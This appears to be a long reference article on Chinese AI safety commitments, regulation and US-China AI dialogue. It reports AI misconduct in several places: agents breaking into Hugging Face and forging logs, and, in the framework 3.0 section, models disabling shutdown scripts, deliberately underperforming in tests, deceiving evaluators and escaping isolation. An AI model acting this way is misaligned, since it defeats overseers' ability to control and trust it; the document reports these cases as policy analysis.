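# Chinese AI safety commitments and cooperation with the United States

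## What the question is and who decides it

Chinese AI safety commitments are public undertakings by China's government and AI companies to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Some are single sentences in speeches, while others are voluntary company pledges or binding rules. They matter outside China because Chinese and American companies build most of the world's most capable AI models, and because the two governments began to talk about the dangers in 2026. Both governments confirmed that they agreed at a September summit in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

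Some AI failures would cross national borders. Reuters correspondent Laurie Chen (2026) described two recent cases in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. In July 2026, nearly 700 rogue agents (programs that pursue a task with little supervision) running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, and forged logs to hide their actions. That spring, another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Neither case involved China, but Chinese officials say they worry about the same kind of failure. President Xi Jinping made AI governance the subject of a speech in Shanghai in July, and weeks later China's internet regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks".

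The United States and China are rivals, and they build the most capable AI. Some of its failures could hurt both countries, and Chinese officials say they are worried about controlling it. The question is whether this makes joint work possible.

President Donald Trump told Fox News in May 2026 that he wanted some AI guardrails, but that they are hard to propose while the United States and China are competing. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces the exchange. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the US National Security Council, discussed the race that month on the ChinaTalk podcast *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* He argued that neither country can make itself safe by winning, because every gain in capability also makes a country more vulnerable. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University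 in Beijing, says the two governments increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic issue but trust each other less.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT or the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi, write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, unlike software that does a single job.

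The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey whose advisory panel includes a Chinese nominee, sorts the risks of such models into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as changes in the job market. Loss of control, in Chinese *shikong* (失控), is a malfunction in which an AI system acts outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop, even if nobody intends harm. Misuse by non-state actors falls under malicious use, such as a criminal gang using a model to attack a hospital's computers or a terrorist group using one to design a biological weapon.

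American and Chinese officials weigh these dangers differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that he wanted a protocol to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told ChinaTalk that people in China have long been more sceptical about terrorists with AI-designed weapons. His explanation, which he called half-baked, was that Chinese leaders feel far more besieged by the United States than by foreign terrorists. Gewirtz disagreed, arguing that the Communist Party plans for worst cases of every kind and is relatively calm about chemical and biological misuse because of its assumptions about how much AI adds to existing means. The disagreement matters because one alarming test result can change assumptions about technology, while a country's sense of who its enemies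 are changes slowly.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or will do, especially anything dangerous. Testers might check whether a model can break into a protected network, or whether it hides its mistakes from the user. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. If a laboratory in either country reports that its tests found nothing dangerous, that is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

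A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) calls a model open-weight when its developer releases the weights for anyone to download, and reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) all release weights. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) points out that the leading Chinese models come with licences that let users modify and redistribute them. Once a model's weights are released, no company or government can recall it, and a skilled user can remove its safeguards.

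This is hard to reconcile with Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The practice is not limited to China, though. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major American laboratory resumed releasing weights in the summer, and that officials in Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

Official dialogue, or Track I, takes place between government representatives. Unofficial dialogue, or Track II, takes place between scholars, scientists and former officials who cannot bind a state. Meetings that mix the two are usually called Track 1.5. In practice, the official and unofficial tracks can overlap. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track II dialogue on AI, also sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the official dialogue, according to one of Chen's sources.

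### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, which usually means freedom from accidents, and security, which means protection from attack or from threats to the state. A Chinese official who promises to uphold AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that escapes its operators' control, a hacker who steals it, or a chatbot that tells people things the Communist Party does not want them to read. The official can use the same sentence in each case, so an English translator has to choose between "safety" and "security".

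Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, showed how much can depend on this with the example of a pledge on AI anquan that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The English version translated the term as "AI safety and security". Among other things, the companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them with awkward questions to see how they respond. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and American developers agree that safeguards against catastrophe are needed.

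Colville compared it with standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator, released a few months later. Ten of the 17 signatories had helped prepare those standards, which also require red-teaming. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly, and guard against 31 main risks. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", including undermining national unity. One sample set of questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. When Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, two named no programme and gave stock statements about the government's good work. A Chinese company that truthfully says it red-teams its models for anquan may therefore mean largely that it tests whether their answers are politically acceptable.

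That is strong evidence about what the regulator puts first, but much weaker evidence that Chinese officials do not care about loss of control, since they could worry about it and still rank it below other concerns. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the 2025 edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework gave more space to misuse and loss of control than the 2024 edition had. When he asked people involved what this meant, they said the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

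The particular harm a Chinese text describes is a better guide to its meaning than the word *anquan*. The term *shikong* is far less ambiguous.

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House says the Chinese side agreed in September to use the term too (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In recent American documents, the phrase therefore does not mean a machine that outthinks people.

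### How close the two countries are

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones, depending on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag was longer for skill at cyberattack and defence. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. These figures compare open models with closed ones, but they are a fair proxy for the gap between the two countries because the leading open models are Chinese and the leading closed models are American.

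Neither government's public claims fit them well. Trump said in May that the United States was leading "by a lot", and Chinese state media said earlier in the year that the gap had "largely disappeared". However, Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in hardware.

People disagree about how the size of the gap affects China's willingness to talk. Bessent said in a May interview, covered by David Lawder of Reuters, that Beijing was interested in guardrails only because of the American lead. If he is right, that interest should fade as Chinese companies catch up. By Gewirtz's argument, it should grow, because a China with stronger models has more to fear from them. Either way, time is short. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, observed that a laboratory nine months behind will have today's most dangerous American capability in nine months, which is less time than most negotiations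 take.

### Who decides

Xi, who leads the Communist Party, has the final say in China, followed by the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of its Standing Committee, coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. The Politburo debates in private, so outsiders have to infer its views from speeches, documents and the remarks of people lower down. Those remarks conflict. After the American company Anthropic showed that its Mythos model could expose serious flaws in software, some people who deal with the Chinese bureaucracy told Sheehan that officials were playing it down, while others said officials seemed shaken.

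Below the leadership several bodies share the work:

- The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad. Its department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team at the first official AI talks in 2024, while the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the CAC played supporting parts, according to Geopolitechs.
- The CAC controls the home market. A company must file a model with it before a legal launch in China.
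- TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, turns general aims into technical requirements and issues the AI Safety Governance Framework.
- Vice-Premier He Lifeng is Bessent's counterpart, and his main business with Washington is trade. When the two met in New York in September, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) put AI in the headline and then gave it a single sentence, after the trade agenda.

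Trump and the White House decide for the United States, and Bessent leads the talks. Michael Kratsios, the top White House adviser on science and technology, deals with China's science minister, Yin Hejun. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips. It further restricted China's access to them in November, the same week Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

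With a finance minister and a trade negotiator in charge, either side can offer an AI measure in exchange for concessions on tariffs or chips. That may help them reach an agreement, but it also makes the agreement vulnerable to the next trade dispute.

Companies would have to carry out most measures, and if He and Bessent made the same promise, their governments would have different means of enforcing it. The CAC can keep a Chinese model off the market. Bessent said in May that everything American developers had done with the government so far was voluntary, and one of Chen's sources said the American side had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks.

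### Cheap words and costly acts

People outside the Politburo can judge whether Chinese concern about AI safety is real by using a test from economics and international relations, which is whether an insincere sender would have sent the same signal. Most speeches are weak evidence because someone who did not mean them could give them just as easily. Stronger evidence comes from actions that an insincere sender would usually find too damaging, such as a regulator enforcing a safety rule against a favoured company, a developer delaying a profitable release, or a government sharing information that a rival could use.

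The logic is that of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

odds after the signal = odds before × (chance that a sincere sender sends it ÷ chance that an insincere sender sends it)

An observer might think a government is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about loss of control. If, to use invented numbers, a sincere government would give a worried speech 95 percent of the time and an insincere one 85 percent, hearing the speech should raise the observer's belief in sincerity from 50 percent to about 53 percent. If a sincere government would hold back an important model 30 percent of the time and an insincere one 5 percent, seeing that should raise the belief from 50 percent to about 86 percent. Holding back the model is stronger evidence almost entirely because an insincere government would rarely do it.

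A sacrifice is weak evidence that China takes AI safety seriously unless safety is the reason for it. Chinese regulators have stopped the country's laboratories from buying Nvidia chips they want, which is expensive, but Gewirtz attributes this to fear of American leverage. The 2,000-question test bank also takes companies effort, but much of that effort goes into political control.

Sheehan says that Chinese laboratories test for frontier risks far less than American ones do, and he attributes this partly to the amount of compulsory compliance work they already have. Their limited testing is therefore a poor reason to conclude that their engineers are unconcerned.

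The same test applies to the United States. In June Trump set up a voluntary framework for cybersecurity reviews of frontier models before release, but by early September his administration had not published the criteria. Around the same time China joined the United States in signing the Carolina Principles, which discourage AI-specific regulation, so even the signals that require little of either government are mixed. The new incident channel also requires fairly little until somebody uses it, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An exchange with real technical detail would require giving something up, so observers could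 learn more from it.

The available evidence is of several kinds, and each has a usual weakness.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches | Which dangers leaders choose to name | Words cost little, and anquan has several meanings |
| Laws, standards and state bodies | What the state demands of companies | Enforcement is hard to see, and many rules concern political content |
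| Company promises and model tests | What developers do before a release | Companies choose what to publish, and models may behave differently under test |
| Records of government talks | What both sides will put their names to | Each government writes its own account, and details stay private |
| Expert meetings outside government | Where specialists can agree | Participants cannot bind a state, and those who attend tend to favour cooperation already |
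| Proposals for joint measures | What might work in principle | Few have had a trial between these two rivals |
| Multilateral proposals | Which rules and institutions China prefers | Concern for safety is hard to separate from the pursuit of influence |
| Strategic argument and historical parallels | Why cooperation might spread or stall | Comparable cases are few, and an analyst can choose the ones that fit |

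## What Chinese leaders have said about AI risk

Chinese leaders have promised "controllable" AI since at least 2017, but Xi apparently did not speak of AI in particular getting out of control until July 2026. The speakers gave up little by making these statements. The statements are more useful read together, because a reader can see which words changed, when, and who was listening.

### From 2017 to the spring of 2025

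The earliest text is the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), in which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerns research and industry, but the cabinet also promised "safe, reliable, and controllable" development and an early-warning mechanism. The harms it named were mostly social, such as disruption to employment and violations of privacy. It also listed "robot alienation", without defining it, among problems for countries to study together. In Marxist usage, alienation occurs when something people have made comes to dominate them, so the phrase is at least loosely related to loss of control.

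In July 2024, the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, adopted a long resolution on reform that included one clause on AI safety. Item 51 of the resolution, *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), ends with a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The rest of the item covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images or video, appears separately in item 40, in a chapter on culture, alongside the management of public opinion.

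The clause's placement helps clarify the ambiguous word *anquan*, because the party listed AI safety with things that can injure the public and addressed control of what chatbots tell people separately. China Media Project (2024) concluded that AI safety had moved rapidly up the party's agenda. One clause in such a long document is modest support for that conclusion, although party officials do treat such clauses as instructions.

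Ding Xuexiang went further when he answered a question after his speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. According to the official account, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), he compared safety measures to a car's brakes, without which a driver would not dare to accelerate. He warned that "disorderly competition" between countries would turn into a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people neglect. He wanted the United Nations to take the central role, as it had in nuclear safety and biosecurity.

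*AI Safety in China #19* (2025), by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, found no earlier case of a Chinese leader using either phrase about international AI competition. Top officials rarely call anything a gray rhino, and when they used the term about finance, government action tended to follow, so it carries more weight than an ordinary figure of speech. But Ding applied the term to competition between states, not to the technology itself. If that competition is the danger, the remedy could just as well be Washington dropping its restrictions on China as testing AI models.

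Five weeks later, according to Concordia AI, the Politburo discussed public safety and again grouped AI with disasters, food and drugs.

The Politburo holds a "collective study session" roughly every six weeks, where an outside expert lectures and Xi speaks. The session on April 25, 2025 was only the second on AI, after one in October 2018. The public account is a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". He did not say which failures to monitor for. Most of his other remarks were about winning superiority in AI, mastering high-end chips and using AI in industry.

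Specialists disagreed about how much of this was new. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, collected their readings in a *Forum* on the session. Singer called the remarks Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date and expected regulation soon. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed. She noted that the summary didn't mention large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), and that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an older specialist in computer vision. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought that the word "unprecedented" was new and a whole paragraph on safety unusual, but that Xi was amplifying existing priorities rather than changing them. ChinaTalk found Xi's requests much more specific than those in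 earlier policy statements.

Toner's point about the lecturer looks weaker in hindsight. That July, Zheng told the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). He gave safety one slide, and nobody outside the April Politburo meeting knows whether he had said the same thing there. Still, the lecturer the leaders had chosen was evidently thinking about runaway self-improvement.

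### "Loss of control" enters the record

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked leader, opened the same conference by arguing that humanity should always control AI. The official summary of his speech differed little from the 2024 summary. Concordia AI staff who attended said his full remarks covered some of these subjects in more depth, but the government did not publish those remarks.

Official summaries of Politburo study sessions can leave out details of what Xi said about risk. On January 30, 2026, the Politburo held a session on "future industries", among them quantum technology, fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces and AI-driven robots. In the official summary, translated by the American think tank CSIS as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asks officials to "guard against related risks". On June 1 the party's main theory journal, Qiushi (2026),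 printed the speech in full as *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (*Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, 2026). In the full text, Xi asks again for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also names the new risks that officials should prepare for: technology out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics and misuse of data.

The January summary had shortened all that to "related risks". The April 2025 session is public only as a summary, so the words that Toner found missing may have been used in the discussion and left out by the drafters. The *Qiushi* text may also differ from what Xi said in January, because editors may revise a speech before printing it. He was also discussing a group of technologies, and his phrase could equally describe an accident in biomanufacturing or a rogue AI.

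On July 8, Xi told a national science conference that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was "increasingly evident". He spoke in Shanghai on July 17.

### The keynote of July 17, 2026

Xi spoke at WAIC in person for the first time, and the government published the full text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). Outsiders had previously known his fuller remarks on AI mostly from Politburo summaries. He recommended keeping technology open, managing its risks, respecting different civilisations and governing AI together.

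In a one-paragraph passage on risk, Xi asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". In the next sentence, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Near the end of the speech, he said AI was advancing at a staggering speed and governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

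Some of the Chinese terms are more specific than others. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, points out that the old term, *kekong* (可控), "controllable", can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. At the April 2025 session, Xi wanted chips and software to be "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), meaning free of troublesome foreign dependence, and later wanted AI itself to be controllable. A government could therefore fulfill a promise of controllable AI by buying Chinese chips.

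*Shikong* (loss of control) is harder to stretch in that way because it describes a failure. But Xi did not say how the failure would happen. It could be a model resisting its operators or spreading faster than regulators can follow.

The phrase translated as "inherent and secondary risks" is *neisheng he yansheng fengxian* (内生和衍生风险). *Neisheng* means "born inside" and would naturally cover a model that behaves unpredictably because of how it learned. *Yansheng* means "derived" and would cover risks that follow from use, such as fraud or unemployment. Xi gave no examples of either, but his use of *neisheng* suggests that he was worried about more than what people do with AI.

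The clause on national security is a familiar Chinese criticism of American policy, above all of the restrictions on advanced chips. Beijing objects to other countries' use of the security argument, but Xi was not denying that AI is a security matter. The Third Plenum had put its clause on AI safety in a chapter on national security. By September, according to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), from the trade site ChinaTechNews, the minister of state security was calling for stronger AI security, and Chinese authorities saw closed American models such as Mythos as a threat.

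The foreign ministry's own summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), leaves out the sentence on loss of control but keeps "always under human control." The omission probably means little, because the ministry cut most of the closing passage that contained the sentence. But in condensing a long speech, diplomats chose to keep the complaint about other countries' national security policies.

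Xi also said that the "fine steed" of AI should gallop with "both speed and stability". Ding made the same point when he spoke about brakes, that control makes it safe to go fast. None of the leaders proposed slowing or pausing AI development. An American negotiator could cite these statements to support warning systems and emergency plans, but not a pause.

### What specialists made of the keynote

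Arcesati, Xiaomeng Lu and Kendra Schaefer wrote about the Shanghai conference for DigiChina's *Forum*. All three thought the speech was significant, but they disagreed about what it signaled.

Arcesati read it as Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. She was not persuaded that he was worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The word "inherent" was one hint that he might be, but she weighed it against an essay in the party's theory journal, apparently Wen (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"). Wen Ping is a pen name used for commentary. The essay is about people who surrender their judgement to algorithms and become "data nodes". Wen cites Marx on machines that come to dominate the people who made them, a concern similar to the cabinet's 2017 worry about "robot alienation".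 The essay does not discuss models that deceive their testers or copy themselves. If it reflects what Xi means by human control, he and an American safety researcher could both endorse the phrase while thinking of quite different problems.

Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She wrote that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, but Xi had now given it a prominent place. In her view, Chinese decision-makers treated the dangers of general-purpose models as distant while their own models lagged, and have more reason to engage now that those models are near the frontier. They also have more to gain from engaging, she argued, because a country that wants to lead must address concerns that others share. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

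The texts support Lu's point about placement. Risk came second to last among Xi's points in the April 2025 summary and last of five in the January 2026 speech, but second of four in Shanghai. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Shanghai event was partly a meeting on global AI governance, where any host would place governance higher. Lu also singled out the call for an early-warning system, which was not new. Xi had asked for nearly the same three systems in April 2025 and again in January, and the cabinet had wanted early warning in 2017. Xi's public use of the words "loss of control" about AI was new.

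Schaefer, who studies technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. She also noted that Xi had recommitted China to open source, despite the growing risk of releasing powerful models that cannot be recalled. She attributed this to the chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Stricter release rules conflict with that commitment, because a regulator that takes loss of control seriously will eventually meet a model that it should not let anyone download. Xi did not indicate what should happen then. Arcesati mentioned media reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese open models, but she could not tell whether the motive was safety or fear of leaking know-how.

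### Quotations chosen to encourage

Many American readers meet these statements in collections such as *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The memo has twelve entries, and its stated purpose is to show China's desire to coordinate. The quotations are real, and some are useful. In 2023, for example, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, warned of AI as a "runaway wild horse" and wanted humans to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". So Chinese diplomats were using this kind of language three years before Xi did.

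MIRI's choice of quotations changes the impression they give, though. Its extract from the keynote stops at "always under human control", just before the sentence on national security. The memo also quotes Ding warning of "reckless competition", where the official English version uses "disorderly". It quotes scientists alongside heads of government, although only the heads of government can commit China to anything.

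A memo of selected quotations hardly helps a reader tell whether Chinese officials are truly worried about AI or performing. Suppose they had made 300 public remarks on AI since 2017 (an invented number). Perhaps 30 would mention loss of control if the officials were worried, and perhaps 15 if they were performing. A compiler who needs twelve good quotations would find them in either case. The share of remarks that mention the danger would help, but a list of highlights doesn't show it. A hawk could use the same method on the same speeches to fill three pages with Xi on winning superiority and seizing the commanding heights of technology.

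### Worry, standing or export controls

There are three common explanations for why Chinese leaders talk about AI risk, and each predicts a different pattern.

If Chinese leaders are really worried about AI risk, we would expect them to discuss it among themselves as well as in front of foreigners, and to become more specific as the technology improves. If they want international standing, they should raise it mostly at international events and also make offers to poorer countries. If they are mainly arguing against American export controls, they should complain about rivalry and restrictions when they discuss the risk, and blame the danger on them.

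Sorting the main statements by audience is a rough way to compare these predictions.

| Statement | Main audience | Language on risk | Complaint about rivalry or restrictions in the same passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet plan, July 2017 | Chinese officials | "Controllable" AI, early warning | No |
| Third Plenum, July 2024 | Party and officials | Oversight of AI safety | No |
| Ding at Davos, January 2025 | Foreign | Brakes, "gray rhino" | Yes |
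| Politburo, April 2025 | Leadership, then the Chinese public | "Unprecedented risks", emergency response | No |
| Li at WAIC, July 2025 | Foreign and Chinese | AI always under human control | Unknown, full text unpublished |
| Politburo, January 2026 | Leadership, then party readers | Technology out of control | No |
| Xi at WAIC, July 2026 | Foreign and Chinese | "Forestall loss of control" | Yes |

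Chinese leaders voiced the complaints only when foreigners were in the audience, but they expressed concern about control to both foreign and domestic audiences. Although seven statements are a small sample, this suggests that their talk of risk is not meant only for foreigners.

Opposition to export controls explains the national security clause in the keynote very well. It also fits Ding's warning about competition, which Concordia AI found consistent with Chinese criticism of the controls. It fits a 2026 *People's Daily* commentary too, which appears in Tracking People's Daily's *Zhong Sheng* under a headline telling the United States to remove barriers to AI cooperation. It explains the words "loss of control" much less well. The 2017 plan came out years before Washington restricted advanced chips. A warning that AI may escape human control is also an awkward argument for selling China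 more AI chips, because an American official could cite it as a reason to sell fewer.

The pursuit of international standing better explains why Xi talks about AI risk. In the keynote, he announced training places for developing countries and praised WAICO, the new cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Singer had noticed in 2025 that Xi's phrase about AI as a "global public good" matched a statement by an international group of AI scientists, as one would expect if his government wanted foreign experts to take it seriously. But Johanna Costigan of DigiChina thinks Beijing's real audience is the large majority of countries without frontier laboratories, which mainly fear exclusion from the AI economy. Xi could have courted them with training places and open models alone, without discussing risk. Standing also explains why he emphasised risk so heavily in Shanghai better than it explains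 why he raised the danger of technology getting out of control in a closed meeting six months earlier.

That meeting is the best evidence in the speeches of real worry. The phrase was missing from the summary issued the next day, so Xi is very unlikely to have used it to impress foreigners. The evidence is limited, though, because the three risks he named are matching four-character phrases in Chinese, the sort of list party drafters write by habit, and none of the published texts describes a scenario, sets a threshold or names a type of model. The speeches resemble the undecided answers Sheehan got from his contacts.

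Chinese leaders' concern about AI risk is probably real but not yet well defined, and they give it more prominence when doing so also helps China's reputation. Xi objected to export controls in the sentence right after the one about keeping AI "always under human control", so American negotiators who quote the first sentence to their Chinese counterparts should expect to hear the second. Whether Schaefer's forecast comes true will show more about how serious the concern is than another speech would. Chinese laboratories can applaud a speech in Shanghai without changing what they do, but a compulsory test for dangerous capabilities could delay their releases while American competitors move ahead.

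## What Chinese law, standards and state bodies require

Developers in China must pass a test before they open a chatbot to the public. The questions mostly concern what the model is willing to write, so a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could pass. Regulators discuss loss of control and biological weapons in more detail than they used to, but almost always in guidance that companies do not have to follow.

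### From a finished model to a public launch

The CAC and six other agencies issued the main binding rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China, but not research or internal company use. TC260 supplied the technical detail in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which became a national standard in 2025.

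A developer with a new chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

1. It checks its training data. Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.
2. It tests the model's answers. Staff put at least 1,000 questions from the test bank to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it ought to answer. A developer therefore cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.
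3. It files the model and its own assessment with the provincial branch of the CAC. Officials can question the model themselves before the service goes on the national list. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model goes through a shorter registration.
4. It labels what the model produces. Since September 2025, providers have had to put a notice that people can see or hear on AI-generated content that might mislead them, and a hidden marker in the file's metadata.
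5. After the launch, it keeps the test bank up to date. If it finds illegal output, it must stop it, adjust the model and report to the authorities.

Formally, the duty to file applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and regulators treat general chatbots as such services. The test bank must cover 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
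| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subverting state power, harming national unity, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, privacy or reputation |
| Answers too unreliable for specialised uses | 2 | Inaccurate answers in a medical service |

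None of the 31 covers a model that deceives its testers, copies itself or attacks a network. They do cover some misuse, because instructions for making a weapon would presumably fail as illegal content. But this kind of test checks only whether a model refuses a request, not how much it knows about pathogens or how well it could attack a network if someone removed its safeguards. Measuring those capabilities matters most for open-weight models.

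The rules apply to public services in China rather than to model weights, so they do not clearly cover a developer that only posts a model for download. Most of the large Chinese laboratories also run chatbots in China, so they have to file their models.

Chinese regulators can set precise, binding thresholds when they decide a harm matters. In 2026 they finished a regulation on AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner. It bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Under what appear to be the same rules, described in the University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*, a provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches a service, makes a major technical change, or reaches a million registered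 users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must also remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use. No Chinese rule sets a comparable trigger for a model's ability to design a virus or attack a power grid.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials have set out their thinking on those dangers mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024. The framework lists risks, pairs them with technical countermeasures, and advises developers, companies and users.

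TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI safety framework on September 9, 2024. SESEC, a European standards project, reprinted the committee's English text as *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The committee warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from humans, which it listed as a future risk under ethics. It also warned that AI could help people without expertise make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. AI Safety in China described the framework's treatment of frontier risks as substantial.

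Version 2.0 followed on September 15, 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found three large changes, two of which relate to catastrophic harm. One was the Chinese government's first authoritative discussion of open-weight models. The drafters warned that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that a defect in a base model can spread to everything built on it. They recommended only that these risks be assessed better, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

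The other was a fuller account of catastrophic risk. The drafters warned that extremists could obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI systems that look up documents as they answer, and said developers should keep sensitive data in those fields out of training. On loss of control, they wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the passages on extreme risks among the most important updates. In a commentary on the CAC's website that China Daily reported, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

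The committee released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, according to a notice on Xinhua's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control much more as a present problem. The committee lists taking system privileges without permission, deceiving evaluators, hiding real abilities and refusing users' instructions among the faults of today's models. In cases described in a boxed passage, some models that were told to shut down disabled the shutdown script and carried on, while others noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse. Still others broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. That last case sounds very much like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face two months earlier, though the committee names no company.

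The preface also mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The committee asks whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo, had used almost the same words in Shanghai in 2025.

Version 3.0 also helps clarify what Xi meant in his July keynote by "inherent and secondary risks", of which he gave no examples. TC260 sorts all AI risks into inherent, application and secondary risks, using the same Chinese words as Xi, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) traces the secondary category to the 2025 edition. So Xi was probably borrowing his regulators' categories. In version 3.0 the inherent risks include models that deceive their testers, and the secondary risks include AI escaping human control. This is some evidence that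 his phrase covered misaligned models, but it is limited because the inherent risks also include biased data, faulty chips and "certain countries" using export controls to cut off supplies.

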